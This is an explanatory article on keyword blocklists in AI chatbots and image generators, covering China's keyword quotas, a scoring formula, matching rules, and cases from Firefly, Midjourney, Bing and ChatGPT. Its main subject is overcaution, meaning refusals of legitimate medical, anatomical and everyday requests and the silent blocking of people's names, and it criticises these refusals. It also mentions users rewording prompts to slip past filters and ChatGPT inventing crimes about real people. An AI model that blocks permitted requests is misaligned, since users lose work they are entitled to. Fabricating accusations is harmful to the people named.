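The block is easier to defend as a temporary measure. A company can ban a phrase in minutes, but changing a model takes much longer, and for a few weeks it may be better to refuse some requests for placards than to keep generating images of demons. Microsoft also blocked both sides of the abortion debate, so it could not fairly be accused of favouring one. But this defence depends on someone later removing the phrases from the list. In its statement, as quoted by Stuff, Microsoft promised continuous monitoring and additional controls but gave no date for lifting the new blocks. The tool also warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations, a risk for any campaigner who kept rewording a request for a placard.

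Lists that grow in this way cover the requests that a journalist or an angry employee happened to try, but miss equally bad ones that nobody has publicised.

### Filling a quota

China tells companies more than most countries do about what a keyword list should look like. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main text requires providers to use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type. For models that run on a user's device, it requires technologies such as keyword libraries to check the output.

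According to the standard's appendix on preparing for a safety assessment, a provider's keyword library should contain at least 10,000 entries, and the provider should update it at least once a week. The library should include at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks, from subverting the state to pornography, that the standard groups under violations of "socialist core values", and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider can choose the other 7,500 freely.

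The standard doesn't supply the words, and Citizen Lab cites earlier research that found no central government list for companies to use. A company that needs 10,000 entries before its assessment therefore has a good reason to copy someone else's list. It can also pad the list with alternative spellings. Each entry counts equally towards the total, even if it blocks thousands of innocent questions.

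The same standard is also meant to limit the blocking of legitimate questions. A service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to induce illegal or "unhealthy" content, and must answer all others. To test this, the provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and assessors try at least 300 of them. The model may refuse no more than 5%, or 15 out of 300. It must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

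The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender, age and health, with at least 20 questions on each topic. This is sensible because a careless list will do the most harm on these topics. A company that filled its quota of keywords for ethnic discrimination with the names of ethnic groups, for example, would probably block too many ordinary questions about those groups.

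However, the cap may not apply to the keyword list. The standard describes the test as one of "the model's refusal behavior", and elsewhere defines model-generated content as the model's output before any other processing. A provider could argue that a block by a separate prompt filter doesn't count. If assessors accepted this, the cap would limit over-refusal by the model but not blocking by the keyword list. The provider also writes the permitted questions itself, and could avoid words it knows would trigger a block or refusal.

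The figures are also less binding than they look. The standard marks the whole appendix "for reference". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

### Scoring words by how often they appear in unsafe texts

An operator with a collection of labelled texts can use word counts to find which words distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. In *EGS*, Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail for chatbots used by schoolchildren, with keywords chosen partly in this way. They began with about 20,000 keywords. They drew on published collections of harmful requests, used a language model to look for candidates with harmless or figurative meanings, and reviewed the candidates by hand.

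Blocking every text that contained any of the 20,000 would have caught far too many legitimate questions, so they gave each keyword w a score:

S(w) = [(a + α) / (b + α)] ÷ [(c + α) / (d + α)]

Here a is the number of unsafe texts that contain the keyword and b is the number that do not, while c and d are the corresponding counts for safe texts. The first bracket gives the odds of finding the keyword in an unsafe text, and the second gives the odds of finding it in a safe one. Their quotient is an odds ratio. A score of 1 means the keyword is equally common in both groups, and a score of 10 means its odds are ten times higher among the unsafe texts. The smoothing constant α, usually 1, prevents division by zero.

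Two invented words, "zarn" and "plimmet", show how the score behaves with 1,000 unsafe texts, 1,000 safe texts and α = 1.

| Word | Unsafe texts with it (a) | Unsafe texts without it (b) | Safe texts with it (c) | Safe texts without it (d) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zarn | 90 | 910 | 30 | 970 | 3.1 |
| plimmet | 40 | 960 | 0 | 1,000 | 42.7 |

For "zarn", the odds are 91/911, or about 0.100, among the unsafe texts and 31/971, or about 0.032, among the safe ones. Dividing the first by the second gives a score of 3.1. For "plimmet", the odds are 41/961, or about 0.043, and 1/1,001, or about 0.001, which gives a score of 42.7. A ban on "zarn" would catch more than twice as many unsafe texts, but its score is much lower because it would also block 30 safe ones.

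Without smoothing, any word that never appeared in a safe text would have an infinite score, even if it had appeared in only one unsafe text. With α = 1, a word in one unsafe text and no safe texts scores only 2.0 and ranks below "zarn", which seems right because a single appearance is very little evidence.

Fei and colleagues ranked the keywords by score and tried blocking on the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. They compared the results by F1 score, which combines precision and recall by dividing twice their product by their sum. The hypothetical filter with a precision of 30% and a recall of 75% would have an F1 score of about 43%. The top 5%, about 1,000 of the 20,000 keywords, did best. After experts had reviewed the words and the system had been running with real users, the researchers removed unsuitable terms, added some dangerous ones that the ranking had missed, and finished with 350.

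Some phrases scored high but were unfit for outright blocking, including "hate speech", "having sex" and "commit crimes". They presumably scored high because people trying to make a chatbot misbehave often name what they want, as in a request to write some hate speech. But teachers and pupils use the same phrases to discuss these subjects. The paper's examples include "What is the difference between free speech and hate speech?" and a question about the legal consequences for teenagers who commit crimes. "Having sex" is hard to avoid in health education. The researchers removed such phrases or gave them less weight.

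The score could not have solved this alone, because it depends on which safe texts are used. The researchers calculated it from texts that were definitely safe or definitely unsafe, which may leave out many of the awkward questions pupils ask. The word "breast" would score low if the safe texts came from a hospital, and perhaps quite high if they came from a forum for landscape painters.

The formula also doesn't account for how rare unsafe requests are. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 real requests are prohibited, the same 2% as in the earlier example, and that each word is as common in real requests as in the samples. Banning "zarn" would then block 18 prohibited requests and 294 legitimate ones. "Plimmet" appeared in none of the 1,000 safe texts, but a word that occurs in 0.3% of all safe texts has about a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of that size. If that were the true rate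 for "plimmet", banning it would block 8 prohibited requests and about 29 legitimate ones. A word can therefore score 42.7 and still block mostly legitimate requests, so a person still has to consider who else might use it.

EGS checks the remaining keywords, which number more than 19,000, only after a semantic classifier has examined the context. The classifier estimates the probability that each sentence in a request is harmful and uses the highest estimate. The system blocks requests that score above 0.92 and passes those at or below 0.04. For those in between, it gives the chatbot extra instructions on how to answer a young person on that subject. A question about violence in history can therefore get a careful answer even if it contains a word from the longer list.

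This division of labour makes sense, but the published results give little evidence on whether the 350 words are the right ones. The researchers report that fewer than 1% of them overlap with the keywords in their test sets, so the list can't have affected the scores much. When they tested parts of EGS separately, they treated the word list and the classifier as a single module. The evidence for the list itself is mainly the method and the experts' judgement.

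### Revising the list after complaints

Even a carefully chosen blocklist will include some words that should not be blocked. The thread in which users asked Adobe to show them Firefly's blocked words also includes dates that show how long Adobe took to remove two of them.

On 31 March 2023 a user asked in the thread why Firefly rejected the word "ominous", and another raised it on 5 April. After someone asked for ominous storm clouds over a hiking bridge, an Adobe employee replied on 26 April that the company had removed the word from its list and that the change would probably appear in the next release. On 16 May, 46 days after the first complaint, Firefly still rejected an "ominous wizard castle". The employee said that day that Adobe had removed the word a few weeks earlier but apparently had not yet put the change into the live product.

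The second word, "handicapped", was harder to decide about. On 30 April a wheelchair user who wanted a sticker for the wheelchair complained that Firefly had rejected "the handicapped symbol on a sticker". Adobe replied on 3 May that it had flagged the word as potentially derogatory and had passed the complaint to internal teams. A second wheelchair user wrote that the word could be used as an insult but wasn't one in itself. The next day another participant suggested that Adobe ask disabled people in the company instead of holding meetings. On 16 May Adobe conceded that it should not have flagged the word and that there had been "some internal miscommunication". The correction reached users on 23 May, and an employee tested both "handicapped" and "handicap" to confirm it.

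Some disabled people find the word "handicapped" offensive, so Adobe had reason to question it. But banning the word did nothing to stop insulting pictures, and some of the people the ban was meant to protect needed to use the word. Adobe could have asked a few of them before adding it to the list, which would have taken less time than the three weeks of complaints and corrections.

In both cases, the delay continued after Adobe had decided. The company seems to have tied list changes to product releases. An operator can instead keep the list in a separate file that the filter reloads, so a deletion takes effect the same day. Companies that follow China's weekly update schedule presumably need a similar setup.

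Keeping the blocked words secret also made the list harder to correct. On 18 April, an Adobe employee wrote that the complaints were now in one thread, to help make the case for showing users the words. Later that month, a user received a warning about a prompt for a spaniel in a bowler hat. When Adobe asked which part it had wrongly blocked, the user replied that this was the problem, because the warning hadn't identified the part. A company that records which entry caused each block can look it up without asking the user, and can also find bad entries that nobody has complained about.

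Sometimes a request is blocked because of its subject rather than a particular word. In June 2026, an Indigenous Tasmanian making an educational animation for children objected that Firefly's filters were blocking the videos (craigmcd, 2026, *content flagging*). A volunteer advised leaving out "boy", "girl", "child" and "children". Adobe's community manager explained that most Firefly models do not make videos of children, and recommended two other companies' models, available through the same service, that do. Taking "boy" off a list would not have changed that policy. An operator has to decide whether a complaint concerns a badly chosen word or a subject the company wants to exclude, and tell the user which.

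Apple's list changed too after the 2021 study. Citizen Lab's *Engrave Condition* (2022) repeated the tests six months later and found that Apple had dropped 31 rules in Taiwan, including all 29 political ones, but had kept the political rules in Hong Kong. Apple had also removed two very broad rules in both places, each banning a single Chinese character wherever it appeared. One character means "feces". The other means "central" and occurs in ordinary words such as the one for "central bank".

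When the rule for "feces" disappeared, the researchers could see that Apple also banned "eat shit". That rule had probably been there all along, but it had no effect while the broader one was in force. Similarly, an operator can delete an entry and find that users' requests are still blocked because another entry matches some of the same text. Running the blocked request again after each deletion, as Adobe did with "handicapped", is a useful check.

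Revision can also make a list broader. In mainland China, Apple added a rule that banned any engraving containing the traditional Chinese character for "love". The rule covered "have sex", "sex" and "Internet love", so Citizen Lab could no longer detect Apple's separate rules against them.

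## Choosing how text is matched against the list

The operator of a blocklist must also decide what counts as a match. For the entry "nude", a match could be those four letters anywhere in the text, the whole word, the word and its plural, or only the phrase "nude woman". Moderators on the chat platform Discord choose between some of these options with an asterisk, according to Discord's *Auto Moderation*. The entry `nude` bans the whole word, `nude*` bans any word that starts with it, and `*nude*` bans the letters wherever they occur.

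### Substrings and whole words

A substring match, the rule that blocked "Scunthorpe", is easy to program and catches many variants. The entry "nude" also blocks "nudes" and "seminude", but it blocks "denuded" too. Short entries cause the most false matches, because a three-letter string appears by chance in other words far more often than an eight-letter one. The entry "ass", for example, matches "glass", "passport" and "embassy".

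In *AI prompt words inappropriately marked as violations* (2024), a thread on Adobe's forum, a Firefly user suspected this fault. The user recalled that "lasso" had repeatedly triggered a message about guidelines, while "lariat", another word for the same rope, went through, and blamed the letters "ass" in "lasso". This is a reasonable guess, but nobody from Adobe confirmed it in the thread, and the user's other complaint counts against it. Firefly had refused "elk antlers with no background" but accepted antlers on deer, reindeer and moose. A volunteer then found that "elk with a blue sky and fall foliage at sunrise" worked.

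Adding words around a banned string can't undo a substring or whole-word match, because the string is still there. If "elk" had been on a list, the volunteer's longer prompt would have failed too. A trained classifier or a check on the finished picture seems a more likely cause, and may also have blocked the lasso border. By 10 December the user could make a lasso border, and both of the volunteer's elk prompts worked, again with no explanation.

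Anyone who gets an unexplained block can try the same test by keeping the suspected word and adding harmless text around it. If the prompt now passes, a plain list containing that word was not the cause. If it still fails, the cause could be a list or a classifier that gives that word heavy weight.

There is less evidence about Nomi, an AI companion app that also generates pictures. RoboRhythms' *Nomi AI Disallowed Term Error on Clean Prompts* (2026), a third-party blog post, claims that Nomi's image filter matches fragments of words. The post cites Nomi's knowledge base on the filter's purpose and the likelihood of false positives, but quotes nothing from the company about matching fragments. Whole-word matching could also explain its examples. Users reported refusals for "holding a baby boy" and "wearing a school uniform", which a list containing the words "baby" and "school" would block.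 RoboRhythms also attributes the rise in complaints to an expansion of the list in March and April 2026, and that expansion could have caused these refusals under any matching rule.

Whole-word matching lets "lasso" and "denuded" through even when "ass" and "nude" are on the list, but it also misses unlisted variants such as "nudes". It is the default in TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering*, a tool for companies that send their requests to language models through a shared gateway.

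Suppliers also disagree about where a word ends. According to Discord's documentation, a keyword must have whitespace on both sides to match, which, taken literally, would let "nude," through because of the comma. According to *Denied words*, a help page from the chatbot supplier ingenious.ai, that company's filter ignores punctuation and capitals, so "crypto" matches "crypto!" and "CRYPTO" but not "cryptography". In program code, underscores matter too, because most pattern-matching software treats them as letters, so a whole-word ban on "gender" doesn't affect "x_gender". This would explain why a participant on GitHub's forum thought the prefix "x_" might get Copilot working again.

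Some documentation doesn't make clear what "exact match" means. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*, written for companies that rent OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, tells them to mark each entry as an exact match or a regular expression, a kind of pattern. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also describes its word filters as "exact match". The term could mean that an entry matches only as a whole word, or that it also matches inside longer words. An operator can find out by banning "nude" and checking whether "denuded" is blocked. On Microsoft's service, a new entry can take about five minutes to work, so an immediate test could give a false result.

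### Stems and phrases

A word-stem match removes word endings before comparing, so one entry covers "kill", "kills", "killed" and "killing". It catches many variants that a whole-word match misses, and it still lets "denuded" through. But the rules for removing endings are crude. The Porter stemmer, a widely used set from 1980, reduces "organization" to "organ". An operator who banned "organs" to stop people arranging illegal sales could block questions about the World Health Organization.

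Other filters catch variants by measuring similarity. Moderation API's *When to use a wordlist* describes a threshold that the customer sets. At 100% the filter requires an exact match, and at 90% it also matches plurals and other tenses. At 50% it accepts similar words, which makes it closer to a semantic classifier than to a keyword blocklist.

A loose comparison might also explain *False Positive*, a complaint on Google's developer forum. A user reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked most prompts naming Rapi, a video game character, and that the same prompt worked without the name. The user guessed that the name was too similar to an "unsafe" word, presumably "rape". But a list that banned the name should have blocked every prompt containing it, and some got through, which suggests that something more than a list was involved.

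In April 2023 a Firefly user whose prompt had failed asked whether the problem was "Brutalism", an architectural style known for bare concrete. Two days later, in *Show words omitted from prompt or violates content guidelines*, an Adobe employee promised to remove "brutalism" from the company's "banned list". The word therefore seems to have had its own entry, rather than being blocked because it shares a stem with "brutal", which an operator might well ban. If so, a stricter matching rule would not have helped.

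An exact phrase match requires several words in a fixed order. It can ban "nude woman" and leave "nude lipstick" alone, but it misses "nude young woman", so the operator needs many more entries.

In September 2023, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator behaved as if it used this rule. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reports that it refused "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius" but drew Roman leaders for "Caesar" and "Aurelius". It also refused "Julius Caesar petting a cat", which is consistent with a blocklist because adding words to the name did not lift the block. Bing blocked Hitler, Stalin, Trump and Biden too, so it plausibly used a list of people's names.

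It is not known why the two Romans would be on such a list. 404 Media guessed that the system might associate Caesar with a famous painting of his assassination. But "Caesar" alone should have the same association, and Bing accepted Caligula and Nero, whose histories are more violent. The other guess was that a popular joke about how often men think about the Roman Empire had prompted so many requests that they set off an abuse detector. Microsoft confirmed neither explanation, saying only that its "measured approach" might block prompts that people did not perceive as harmful. The following month, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts*, the tool was showing users a warning that "even safe content can be blocked by mistake". Microsoft has therefore acknowledged false positives, but has not said that a list of phrases caused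 these two.

### Six phrases and four rules

Suppose an operator wants to block pictures of naked people and tries four case-insensitive rules, each with a single entry. The first three phrases in the table are legitimate requests and the last three are prohibited.

| Phrase | Substring "nude" | Whole word "nude" | Word stem "nude" | Exact phrase "nude woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a denuded hillside | **False positive** | Passes | Passes | Passes |
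| a nude lipstick | **False positive** | **False positive** | **False positive** | Passes |
| a menu design | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| a nude woman | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| two nudes on a sofa | Blocks | **Miss** | Blocks | **Miss** |
| a woman with no clothes on | **Miss** | **Miss** | **Miss** | **Miss** |
| **Errors** | 2 false positives, 1 miss | 1 false positive, 2 misses | 1 false positive, 1 miss | 0 false positives, 2 misses |

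The substring rule blocks four phrases, two of them correctly, so its precision is 50% and its recall is 67%. The exact-phrase rule has 100% precision but only 33% recall. The stem rule does better than the whole-word rule here, but it would have done worse if the list had banned "organs" and one of the phrases had contained "organization".

These totals don't show which rule works best in practice, because they count each phrase once, and some phrases are requested more often than others. A cosmetics company would often receive requests for nude lipstick, so it might prefer to match the exact phrase and accept more misses. A drawing app for young children would rarely receive such requests and could reasonably choose the stem rule.

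### Regular expressions

A regular expression compactly describes a set of strings. In `\bnudes?\b`, each `\b` marks the edge of a word and the question mark makes the "s" optional, so the pattern matches "nude" and "nudes" but not "denuded". The longer pattern `\bnude (\w+ )?woman\b` allows one extra word in the middle, so it matches "nude young woman" but not "nude lipstick". Apple's "regexReject" rules are regular expressions.

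Discord recommends patterns to moderators who would otherwise have to think of 50 variations of "free Nitro" (Nitro is its paid subscription). A pattern can also match text that nobody could list in full. For example, a company could use a pattern that matches any e-mail address to stop a chatbot from printing its customers' addresses.

Patterns are easy to get wrong. The vertical bar in `nude|naked` means "or". With an extra bar at the end, as in `nude|naked|`, the pattern matches "nude", "naked" or an empty string. Every text contains an empty string, so the filter blocks everything. Discord warns that a faulty pattern could stop all users from sending acceptable messages, and advises moderators to test a few messages that should pass as well as a few that should not. Simpler rules are worth testing this way too.

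### Normalising the text first

Filters usually normalise text before comparing it with the list, which means they convert different forms of a character or word to a single form. The simplest step is to ignore capitalisation. A computer can store "é" as one character or as "e" followed by a separate accent, and a direct comparison treats the two as different even though they look identical on screen. Japanese and Chinese keyboards can produce extra-wide Latin letters, which have different character codes from ordinary ones. Some users choose unusual characters to evade a filter, but others have simply pasted text from a document.

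Each of these conversions can cause new errors. If the filter removes accents, the Spanish word "año", meaning "year", becomes "ano", meaning "anus". A list that bans "ano" will then block Spanish requests for a New Year's card. How capitals convert to lowercase also depends on the language. Turkish has both a dotted "i" and a dotless "ı", and "I" is the capital of the dotless one. Software that follows Turkish rules therefore turns "BIKINI" into "bıkını", which doesn't match the entry "bikini".

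Removing spaces is even riskier. It catches "n u d e", but it also turns "menu design" into "menudesign", which contains "nude". Adding this step would increase the substring rule's errors in the table from three to four.

The filter also needs to check the same text that the model receives. In February 2026 a Firefly user could not get a picture of "a sunny day overlooking a desolate alien planet". In *Limitation of Adobe Generative AI user guidelines* (2022), a long-running forum thread, the user reported that "over-looking" passed, and that Firefly then changed the word back to "overlooking". If a word list caused the block, Firefly must have checked the prompt before correcting the spelling, which let the hyphenated word past the list. Correcting the spelling first would have blocked both versions.

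But that is only one possible explanation. "Overlooking" contains no obvious banned string, the user didn't identify one, and Adobe has not confirmed that the word was on a list. The user reported only one successful attempt with the hyphen, which could have been luck if the system also checks the finished picture. Trying each spelling several times would have given better evidence.

### Other languages

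Whole-word matching relies on spaces between words, which Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't normally use. A rule that requires whitespace on both sides would miss a banned Chinese word in almost any ordinary sentence. Substring matching would find the word, but would also flag text where the end of one word and the start of the next happen to spell it.

Suppose a shop's chatbot bans 拍卖, the Chinese word for "auction". It tells a customer 乒乓球拍卖完了, "the table-tennis bats have sold out". The fourth character, 拍, ends the word for "bat" and the fifth, 卖, begins "sold out", but together they spell "auction". Software can divide the sentence into words before checking it, but only the context shows which division is right, because the same seven characters can also mean "the table-tennis ball auction is over".

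German uses spaces but joins nouns and adjectives into long compounds. A whole-word ban on "nackt" ("naked") misses "Nacktfoto", a nude photograph. A substring ban catches it but also blocks "Nacktschnecke", the ordinary word for a slug, which literally means "naked snail". Splitting compounds into their parts doesn't prevent this, because "nackt" is one of the parts. The operator can add "Nacktschnecke" to an allow list of exceptions. Discord accepts up to 100 exceptions for each custom keyword rule, which is enough for known false matches but not for every compound a German speaker might invent.

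A word can also be harmless in one language and banned in another. "Gift" is German for "poison", so an operator might reasonably put it on a German list. If the operator applies that list to English requests too, it blocks requests about birthday gifts. No matching rule can prevent this, because the two words have the same letters. The operator has to record the language of each entry and identify the language of each request.

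It is difficult to identify the language of a short request. In April 2023, one Firefly user complained in the thread about blocked words that the program had not accepted "Moby Dick" as valid English, and another that "scratchboard" had produced an "unsupported language" error. Without the first user's explanation, people would probably blame the rejection of "Moby Dick" on the word "Dick".

### What better matching can repair

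Better matching can prevent most blocks that occur because a harmless word happens to contain a banned string. A whole-word rule allows "Scunthorpe" and another Firefly user's request to draw a sextant, and an exception allows the German word for slug. These fixes take little work, so operators have little excuse for still using substring matching on short English words.

Better matching helps much less when the user meant to type the banned word. Firefly users reported trouble with "bullet" in a request for a bullet chart, a type of bar chart, and with "knob" in the name of a company that wanted a logo. In December 2024, another user in the same thread asked Adobe to recognise that "shooting" a photograph and "bleeding" colours are harmless. An Adobe employee had already confirmed in April 2023 that "context and intent are not being interpreted by our model at this time".

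After the first complaint, the operator can allow the phrase "bullet chart", but would need separate exceptions for "bullet train" and "bullet points". A whole-word rule also blocks the nurse's request for a diagram, because it matches "breast" just as a substring rule does. To let the request through, the operator has to remove the entry, write an exception, or use a semantic classifier.

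## Medical terms, personal names and other legitimate requests that were blocked

In 2023, a reporter writing about efforts to outlaw abortion pills asked two image generators for "pills used in medication abortion" in the style of Matisse. Neither produced the image, according to The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion*. Midjourney replied that "abortion" was a banned word and warned that anyone who got around the filter to break its rules could lose access. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 replied only that the request might not follow its content policy.

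Midjourney matched the word correctly, so whole-word matching would not have prevented the refusal. The refusal was still a false positive, because a painting of some pills contains neither nudity nor gore. The cause of DALL·E 2's refusal is less certain, since the message didn't include a blocked word and a classifier could have produced the same result.

### Reproductive terms in Midjourney

The same list blocked a request from Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, for a fun picture of a placenta. Rockwell wanted it as a present for a friend, a cell biologist who studies the organ. Rockwell then looked for other banned words and sent the findings to MIT Technology Review. Midjourney rejected "fallopian tubes", "mammary glands", "sperm", "uterine", "urethra", "cervix", "hymen" and "vulva", but accepted "liver" and "kidney". The Intercept's reporter later found that it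 also banned "condom", "IUD" (intrauterine device, a contraceptive) and "speculum" (the instrument doctors use to examine the vagina and cervix), but accepted "stethoscope".

Midjourney said it aimed for the equivalent of a PG-13 film rating, and OpenAI said it aimed for the milder PG with DALL·E 2. Midjourney's rules excluded gore, nudity and sexual organs, and OpenAI's were similar. According to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), Midjourney's founder, David Holz, described the word bans as a temporary measure against violent and sexualised pictures while the company "improves things on the AI side". Moderators watched how people used particular words and the resulting pictures, and changed the bans from time to time.

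Those moderators could have calculated what share of the pictures generated from prompts containing a banned word, such as "cervix", broke the rules. Nobody outside the company can calculate the ban's precision without that figure.

For some blocked words, a high share of requests may well have produced unsuitable images. When asked for a Black woman fighting for her reproductive rights, Midjourney drew a figure with bared breasts and an angry scowl, whereas one person's request for male protesters produced serious-looking, fully clothed men. A study by Aylin Caliskan, Bill Howe and others at the University of Washington had found that AI models tend to sexualise women, particularly teenagers. When users reworded medical requests to get past the filter, some of the resulting images contained nudity and wounds. A nurse who asked Midjourney for a diagram of a cervix might have received an image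 that a clinic could not print. But Midjourney had accepted the prompt that produced the bare-breasted woman, so banning anatomical terms had not stopped it from generating images of undressed women.

Howe's main criticism, he told The Intercept, was that the developers were "just playing whack-a-mole" with words, though he did not think they were deliberately censoring information about women's health. In his view, a company should correct the bias by filtering the pictures before training or using similar techniques partway through. Both are slow and expensive, so companies locked down the prompts instead, which was the cheapest and quickest option. He gave no counts, but said the result was "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives", and a tool with which a scientific discussion of reproduction was basically impossible.

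Howe was right that the bans left the fault in the model, and Holz, who called them temporary, hardly disagreed. But filtering the training data can also go wrong. OpenAI had tried it, and the resulting model drew women less often. The company said that pictures of women were more likely to look sexualised, so the filter had removed more of them. A temporary ban can also be defended, like Microsoft's block on "pro choice", on the grounds that changing a model takes time.

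The breadth of Midjourney's stopgap is harder to defend. "Speculum" and "IUD" name small manufactured objects. If the model put a naked patient into every picture of a speculum, Midjourney had a reason to ban the word, but it could have checked this in an afternoon by generating a few hundred pictures. Otherwise, Midjourney probably banned the word because it relates to the same subject as the other words on the list.

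Midjourney told users more about blocked words than Adobe told users of Firefly. Its refusal message named the word, and PetaPixel reports that its guidelines page listed the automatically banned words. But Midjourney also temporarily locked out some users for typing one, which is a severe response to someone who wants an image of a placenta for a friend.

Renee Bracey Sherman, director of We Testify, a nonprofit that promotes the stories of people who have had abortions, worried that word bans on such platforms cut off poor people and women of colour from information they desperately need. This concern seems overstated for image generators, because nobody should learn how to take a medicine from a picture generated by Midjourney. It applies much better to chatbots, which people do ask about medicines. The image bans mainly affected people who make pictures about reproduction, such as teachers,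 illustrators and campaigners. One Midjourney user complained that it was now "pretty hard to create images with feminist themes".

### Names that ChatGPT could not write

At the end of November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped working when it encountered the name "David Mayer". A reporter testing this for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found two more such names, both of law professors. Typing any of the three, even in the middle of a long conversation, produced the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. A law student who pasted in a reading list on internet regulation would presumably have lost the conversation if the list included Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor whose work often appears on such lists.

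The software was probably checking ChatGPT's answers, not just users' prompts. ChatGPT also failed when someone asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left, a prompt that a plain filter would have passed because it didn't contain the forward spelling. The political cartoonist Ted Rall, whose name had the same effect, recounts in *I Have Been Un-personed by ChatGPT* that he asked whether there were any left-wing political cartoonists named Ted. ChatGPT began "Yes, there are left-wing cartoonists" and then gave the error.

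A post on OpenAI's user forum, *David Faber's name triggers error in ChatGPT*, describes tests with the name of a presenter on the business channel CNBC. His full name caused an error in ChatGPT, but "David Fabr", "avid Faber" and the names of other CNBC journalists did not. The full name also worked when the user reached OpenAI's models through the API, the connection that outside programmers use. If the model itself had caused the error, it should have appeared there too. The tests suggest that the ChatGPT product uses a list of full names, separate from the model.

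OpenAI has confirmed only part of this. ZME Science reports that the company told the Guardian "one of our tools" had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. A spokesman quoted in Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* said ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, but declined to discuss individual cases. The reasons in the table are therefore mostly inferred from what each person had said or done beforehand.

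| Name | Best-known bearer | Possible reason for the block | Last dated report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over a false story that he had committed a crime | Blocked, December 2024 |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Wrote about a false story of sexual harassment | Blocked, April 2025 |
| Ted Rall | American cartoonist | Wrote a newspaper article about whether to sue | Mixed results, April 2025 |
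| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection official | Asked OpenAI to erase his data | Blocked, December 2024 |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None known | Blocked, December 2024 |
| David Faber | CNBC presenter | None known | Blocked, December 2024 |
| David Mayer | Uncertain | A mistake, according to OpenAI | Working, December 2024 |

Hood's case is the clearest. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* says a reader of the site noticed the error with Hood's name in 2023, about a month after the threat to sue. Turley's case is similar. ChatGPT had invented a harassment claim against him from a student trip to Alaska that never took place, and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) says that he did not sue and that OpenAI never contacted him, but that his name had produced an error for more than a year.

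Zittrain's name doesn't fit the pattern well, since he had neither threatened OpenAI nor asked it to remove him. Some people suspected the cause was the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, which cites work by both professors. But when 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited in the suit, ChatGPT answered normally.

A complaint about a wrong birthday helps explain why OpenAI would choose such a blunt method. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) describes the privacy group's complaint to the Austrian data protection authority. ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure, and European law entitles people to have false data about them corrected. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It said it could block data on prompts containing the person's name, but this would also block everything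 else about the person. A language model produces a date of birth from the same billions of numbers that produce all its other answers, so there is no separate entry to correct, and the quickest remedy is to add a filter outside the model.

There is a case for blocking the name of someone in Hood's position. A chatbot that tells strangers someone is a criminal does more damage than one that stops responding at their name, and Hood had demanded that OpenAI do something. The argument is much weaker for people who never asked for a block. Turley complained that OpenAI had erased him without correcting the error. Rall, who sells cartoons and books, thought it bad for business that people who looked him up in ChatGPT would find nothing.

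The filter also couldn't catch false answers about Rall's work that left out his name. When he asked who had won a cartooning award that he had received in 1995, ChatGPT named another cartoonist, and it credited one of his books to a children's author. Rall took this as a refusal to admit that he existed. A simpler explanation is that the model hallucinated, as it had in 2023 when it described a trip to Uganda that he never made.

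### Why namesakes lost their names too

A blocklist entry for "David Mayer" applies to everyone with that name. Many users suspected that the block concerned David Mayer de Rothschild, an environmentalist from the banking family, and conspiracy theories followed. He told the Guardian that he had never asked for a block. ZME Science found that ChatGPT discussed "David de Rothschild" freely and crashed only when it began to write "David Mayer".

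Another candidate was David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who had died the year before, aged 94. A Chechen militant on a terrorism watch list had once used the same name as an alias, and in his last years the professor had travel plans thwarted, payments frozen and academic letters blocked as a result. OpenAI would not say whether this was connected to ChatGPT's problem with the name. His daughter thought he would almost have enjoyed the affair, because it vindicated his efforts to clear his name.

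An operator that has to suppress a false story could use a narrower rule, such as blocking "Brian Hood" only when "bribery" is nearby. Other people named Brian Hood could then use ChatGPT to write their CVs. But the filter would also block true accounts of how the mayor reported the bribery to the police, because they would contain the same two terms. A semantic classifier could in principle distinguish true accounts from false ones if it had the correct facts to compare them with.

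Web search can supply those facts. In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint because ChatGPT had told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his children. *AI hallucinations* (noyb, 2025) acknowledges that by then ChatGPT had begun searching the web for people when users asked who they were, and that it no longer repeated the story. The group still objects that the false data may remain in the model. For Holmen, though, web search stopped the false story, as a name block would have, and left his name usable.

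### Whether the names are still blocked

OpenAI unblocked the name "David Mayer" within days. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that the name worked by Tuesday 3 December 2024, but the names of Hood, Turley, Zittrain, Faber and Scorza still did not. The quick fix suggests that OpenAI could easily remove a name from its blocklist once it decided to.

Rall wrote in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* that he was still getting the error in the spring of 2025. A reader who tried his name got the error, then entered their own name and got it again, followed by a short description of Ted Rall. On 25 April, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, reported that "Who is Jonathan Turley?" had failed repeatedly. The group saw this as political bias because ChatGPT readily described one of Turley's opponents. The other names don't support that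 reading, since Rall is on the left, and an Australian mayor and a business presenter have no obvious connection to an American argument about free speech.

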